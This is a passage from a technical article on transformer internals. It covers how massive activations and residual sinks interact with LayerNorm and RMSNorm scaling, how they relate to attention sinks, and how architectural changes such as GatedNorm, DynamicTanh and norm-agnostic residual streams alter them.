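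With several large entries $A_i$, centring removes a share $(\sum A_i)^2 / (d \sum A_i^2)$ of their squared length. This share depends on their signs. The two average values in Llama-2-7B have opposite signs and partly cancel in the mean, so centring would remove only 0.003%. In Llama-2-13B, which has a width of 5,120, both are negative (−1,277.5 and −787.8), and centring would remove 0.037%. Sun, Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm. In both models, the massive activations almost entirely set the divisor and push the other entries towards zero.

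### When the gain is zero

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ more in what the readers receive. If the gain on coordinate $k$ is zero, an outlier of size $A$ there is exactly scale-only under RMSNorm. Under LayerNorm, centring also subtracts $A/d$ from every other coordinate, so a reader with weights $w$ receives an extra

$$-\frac{A}{d\,\sigma}\sum_{i \neq k} w_i\gamma_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation with the outlier included. The extra term vanishes only if the reader's gain-weighted weights on the other coordinates sum to zero.

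For example, take the stream $(2, -1, -1, 0)$ with gains $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ and put an outlier in the last coordinate.

| Size of outlier | Reader (1, 0, 0, 0), RMSNorm | Reader (1, 0, 0, 0), LayerNorm | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0), RMSNorm | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0), LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.633 | 1.633 | 2.449 | 2.449 |
| 8 | 0.478 | 0 | 0.717 | 0.816 |
| 16 | 0.247 | −0.284 | 0.371 | 0.426 |

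For the reader $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, the outlier changes only the scale of the signal under both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For the reader $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, LayerNorm's mean subtraction cancels the signal when the outlier is 8 and reverses its sign when the outlier is 16.

A width of four exaggerates the problem. The constant that centring spreads over the other coordinates has a length of about $A/\sqrt{d}$. At a width of 4,096, an outlier ten times as long as the rest of the stream adds unwanted content about 16% as long as the rest. The unwanted content is as long as the rest when the outlier is 64 times as long. Massive activations can exceed that, as in the example with a factor of 93, but by then hardly any of the original signal is left. After normalisation, the constant levels off at about $-1/\sqrt{d}$ per coordinate, or −0.016, however large the outlier is.

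### Attention sinks as a rival explanation

Massive activations may exist mainly to control attention. An attention head's weights over the tokens must add up to one, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many heads therefore put most of their attention on the first token or a delimiter. A token used this way is called an attention sink. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, massive activations give such a token a nearly constant key, which attracts attention, and a nearly constant value, which acts as a bias on the head's output.

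They tested this by training GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. After 50,000 steps, the model performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. Three other ways of adding a bias to attention did not remove them.

In this explanation, attention has to read the massive activations themselves as well as respond to the scale. Earlier work by Sun, Chen and colleagues supports this. They note that setting an unusual normalisation weight in Llama-2-13B to zero ruins the model's performance, and that the weight belongs to coordinate 2100, one of the two with massive activations. Zeroing the weight would not change the coordinate's effect on the scale in that layer, so the model seems to need the coordinate as a direct input too. The large scale still matters because it suppresses the token's own content and so keeps the key constant.

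*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) connects attention sinks to the unembedding. Cancedda ranked directions in the residual stream by how strongly Llama 2's unembedding responds to them and called the weakest 5% "dark". In Llama-2-13B, an early MLP writes a very long vector to the first token, almost entirely within the model's 256 dark directions. Removing the dark component from the first token alone raised the loss sharply.

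This vector resembles the output of an entropy neuron, but later layers erase it before the final normalisation, so it doesn't make the prediction less confident in the same way. Attention in the middle layers also reads it. A direction can therefore be close to null for the unembedding and still be read by other parts of the model.

For the other tokens, Cancedda swapped components between different texts at the same position. The loss was not especially sensitive to swaps in the dark directions, and he concluded that their main function is to support attention sinks. However, the swapped components may have had similar lengths, which would leave the scale almost unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about whether dark content gates ordinary tokens.

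Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated massive activations from attention sinks by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how often heads concentrate attention on a sink. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so one coordinate's value cannot reduce another's.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
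|---|---|---|---|
| Before each layer (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each layer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each layer, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The models still formed attention sinks and predicted text just as well without activations in the thousands, so massive activations are one way to make a sink, and models can learn others. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8% and perplexity rose slightly to 10.4.

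### Outliers that appear on most tokens

Attention cannot explain every outlier. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* describes residual sinks, which are coordinates that are unusually large on nearly all tokens. GPT-OSS adds a learned sink to its attention, and Qwen3-Next adds a learned gate. Neither has prominent massive activations, and the largest activation in Qwen3-Next is only 38.5, but both still have residual sinks at a few fixed coordinates.

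The gains suggest that residual sinks act through the scale. In a hybrid model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 is the residual sink. Most gains are close to 1, but the gain on coordinate 304 falls as low as 0.004, which is very nearly the zero-gain case.

The paper also proves a bound on the root mean square of RMSNorm's output. If the outlier makes up a fraction $r$ of the stream's length and its gain is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest gain $\gamma_{\max}$, the output is at most

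$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.004$, the limit is 44% of the largest gain. If the other gains are equal, this is the same weakening as for any perpendicular scale-only write.

A constant outlier would have a different use. Suppose one coordinate is always 30, and the rest of the stream has length 3 on one token and 6 on another. Without the outlier, normalisation would give the rest the same length on both tokens. With it, the total lengths are 30.15 and 30.59, so the rest is still 1.97 times as long on the second token after normalisation. The outlier makes normalisation almost linear, so components that read the stream can detect how long the rest of it is. Replacing each residual sink with its average, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did for massive activations, would help to show whether a model uses the sink to preserve this information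 or varies it as a gate.

### Training without outliers, or with an explicit gate

If outliers are useful for setting the scale, preventing them should harm a model, and an explicit gate should make them unnecessary. *A Unified View* tests both predictions in models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
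|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 or 10 | training diverged | – |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
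| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Most of the harm from capping seems to involve attention. A cap of 10 made the ordinary model diverge, but it raised the loss by only 0.003 when attention had its own gate. The table has one loss per configuration, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

PreAffine gives clearer evidence that residual sinks matter for the scale. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before RMSNorm, so a coordinate can be large inside the normalisation without being large in the residual stream. In one coordinate, this factor reached 7.19, while the gain after normalisation was only 0.06. Together they multiply the coordinate's direct contribution to the output by 0.43, but the first factor alone multiplies its squared contribution to the scale by about 52. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such a pair unless the larger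 scale was useful.

GatedNorm adds an explicit gate after RMSNorm. A small network with a bottleneck of 16 units takes the normalised stream as input and multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. However, GatedNorm is more flexible than the scale, which multiplies every coordinate by the same number. With a single gate value per token instead, the residual sinks shrank about as much, but performance was close to the baseline. The outliers therefore seem to substitute for a gate on the whole vector, while most of GatedNorm's improvement comes from controlling coordinates separately.

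Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no drop in quality with DynamicTanh, but in *A Unified View* it raised the loss by about 0.25, which corresponds to a 29% higher perplexity. Learning rates may account for much of the difference. The baseline in *A Unified View* used 0.0043, and DynamicTanh trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline. Normalisation may thus matter mostly because it keeps training stable at high learning rates. Adding gates in attention and after DynamicTanh reduced the loss to 1.969, only 0.018 above that of the RMSNorm model with comparable gates.

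### First tokens in GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The GPT-2 models with fixed divisors provide another test, because lengthening the stream no longer shrinks the contents that a layer reads. Baroni and colleagues measured the length of the first token's stream in GPT-2 Medium. With LayerNorm, it jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. After fine-tuning with fixed divisors, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network.

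A change like this was necessary because a stream of length 3,600 would now reach the readers at several times the usual size. The fine-tuning also penalised differences in length between tokens, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same pattern without the penalty.

The first token still attracts a lot of attention, as the share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The conference slides by Baroni and colleagues describe first-position tokens as "no longer special", but this is true only of the length of their vectors, not of the attention they receive. As in the 7-billion-parameter models, attention sinks do not depend on the first token having a very long vector.

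### Storing length separately from direction

One recent architecture takes control of the stream's length away from individual writes. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, store the direction of the stream as a vector $\bar R$ of fixed length $\sqrt{d}$, and its size as a separate number $\rho$. Each layer's update $u$ is perpendicular to $\bar R$ and also has length $\sqrt{d}$. The new values are

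$$\bar R_{l+1} = \frac{\bar R_l + a_l u_l}{\sqrt{1 + a_l^2}}, \qquad \rho_{l+1} = \rho_l\sqrt{1 + a_l^2}$$

The strength $a_l$ is the product of a learned maximum for the layer and a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the token.

This design still allows scale gating in the middle layers, because every update divides the existing content of $\bar R$ by $\sqrt{1 + a_l^2}$. But it limits how much one layer can change the stream. The learned maximum of $a_l$ starts at $1/\sqrt{l}$, which is 0.25 at layer 16, where an update leaves at least 97% of the existing content. Unless training raised this maximum very far, no single layer could write a massive activation many times as long as the rest of the stream.

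Scale gating disappears at the output, where the model multiplies the cosine between $\bar R$ and each token's embedding by $\rho$. This product depends on the full stream $\rho\bar R$, which is not divided by its length. If an update is perpendicular to every token's embedding, $\rho$ rises by the same factor by which the cosines fall, so the logits stay the same and an entropy neuron would not affect them. Figliolia and Millidge call $\rho$ an inverse temperature and suggest that its larger values in deeper models reflect more confident predictions. But a larger $\rho$ need not make predictions more confident, because some of the added length may lie in directions that overlap little with the embeddings.

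The architecture also mean-centres every embedding and every update, which Figliolia and Millidge found improved numerical stability and performance. This leaves the uniform direction unused, as in the models that Jiang and colleagues converted.

Figliolia and Millidge compared the design with ordinary transformers at five depths, from 18 to 40 layers. Each model had about 900 million parameters, of which 150 million were active per token, and trained on 50 billion tokens. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and the deepest models improved most. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40. They also report weaker attention sinks and fewer outliers.

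So a transformer of this size can work without massive writes and without controlling its confidence through the final scale. The comparison doesn't rule out that it needs a substitute for them, because the new design also gives every layer a token-dependent gate on its output, which could be that substitute.
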